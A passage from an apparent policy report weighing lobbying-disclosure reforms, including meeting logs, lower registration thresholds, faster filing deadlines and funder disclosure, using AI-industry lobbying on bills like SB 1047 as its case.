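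The log should cover executives as well as lobbyists. The best-connected opponents of SB 1047 were investors and company heads, and Canada already requires companies to list senior officers who lobby. Officials could keep the log themselves, as European commissioners do, which would also cover contacts with people who never register. Whoever keeps it, the log would miss unplanned phone calls between friends, and officials' closest contacts are the most likely to talk that way.

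Federal lobbyists already report bill numbers, so reporting their position on each bill would take little extra work. It would also make spending figures more informative. Outside firms earned $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 from both AI companies and their opponents, and nobody can tell how much came from each side. The public would learn less about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly took public positions, than about the trade groups and lesser-known clients that made up much of the AI lobbying. A lobbyist who reports "neutral" should also have to state the change the client wants. Otherwise, federal data might have the same gap as Iowa's, where a "neutral" report doesn't show what the client wants.

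**A lower threshold.** If Congress required a log but kept the 20 percent rule, firms would have a reason to leave sensitive calls to people who don't register. D'Este and colleagues suggest better monitoring or a lower percentage. A fixed number of hours would be better than a percentage, because other work for the client wouldn't affect whether someone had to register. The rule should also cover people who spend many hours planning a client's lobbying but don't contact officials themselves. The Canadian evidence suggests a lower threshold would mostly add names, so it ranks below the first two rules.

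This rule would burden small groups the most. In *New Federal Lobbying Registry Rules Might Consider You a Lobbyist*, a guide from the small-business lobby CFIB, two co-owners each spend three hours preparing for a one-hour meeting with an official, and together they reach Canada's eight-hour threshold with that single meeting. Krynitzki (2026), in *Policy Advisory*, warns charities and foundations that ordinary dealings with officials may now require registration. *Tighter registration threshold for lobbying means more transparency* (Cnockaert, 2025) reported that Canadian lobbyists also complained about the paperwork.

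In the United States, 85 of the 95 lobbyists who answered GAO's question said the quarterly reports were very or somewhat easy to file, but they already had filing systems. Ireland exempts most employers with ten or fewer staff who lobby on their own behalf, and a similar exemption would spare the co-owners from reporting. It should not cover a small group that a large company pays to lobby on the company's behalf.

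A lower threshold also comes closer to the constitutional limit. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes lobbying. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier disclosure law only after reading it narrowly to cover direct contact with members of Congress. Courts would probably accept a rule for paid lobbyists who contact officials. They might be more sceptical of one that covered people who only give advice, and they could well strike down one that covered unpaid citizens.

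Reporters uncovered both Amazon's draft of Virginia's privacy law and Workday's confidential model bill. A rule requiring lobbyists to declare the text they write would be easy to evade, because a lobbyist can dictate a clause over the phone or let a friendly legislator retype it. A more practical rule would have committees publish the letters and proposed amendments that registered lobbyists send them. Software could then compare the proposals with the final bill. California already gives people the right to request the letters, so the state would only need to put them online.

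**Filing before the vote.** The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill at the start of July 2025, almost three weeks before companies had to report their lobbying for April to June. A monthly deadline like Canada's would also have been too late for SB 53, which passed eight days after its last amendments. A useful rule would require lobbyists to report within a day or two while a bill is moving. That would help opponents and reporters respond in time, but it would add little for a researcher who studies the bill a year later. It also would not work for the must-pass packages that matter most in Congress, because party leaders can add a paragraph hours before the vote. Frequent deadlines would be hardest on small groups. Even with Canada's monthly deadline, lobbyists file about 6 percent of meeting reports late.

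**Past jobs and clients.** Federal lobbyists must list government jobs from the previous 20 years when they first register for a client. Anyone can find a contract lobbyist's other clients by searching the reports. The main problem is accuracy. Congress could fix much of it by checking names against its own payroll records, as commercial databases already do. A single record for each lobbyist, with one identification number, would make generalists easier to find, though it would not show what they know.

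Requiring coalitions to disclose their funders would reveal the least new information about the AI bills, since many trade associations already list their members. It also would not show whether a member agreed with a particular position. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's audits while TechNet argued against them on the industry's behalf.

Requiring advocacy groups to name every donor would also carry more legal risk. A federal appeals court upheld the present rule on coalitions in 2009, after the National Association of Manufacturers challenged it, but that rule covers only members who help direct the lobbying. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights group, because members could face reprisals. A rule covering every donor would invite the same objection, particularly from groups whose supporters work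 for the companies they criticise. It also would not reach the undisclosed election money that Campaign Legal Center wants new transparency rules to expose, because election law governs that spending.
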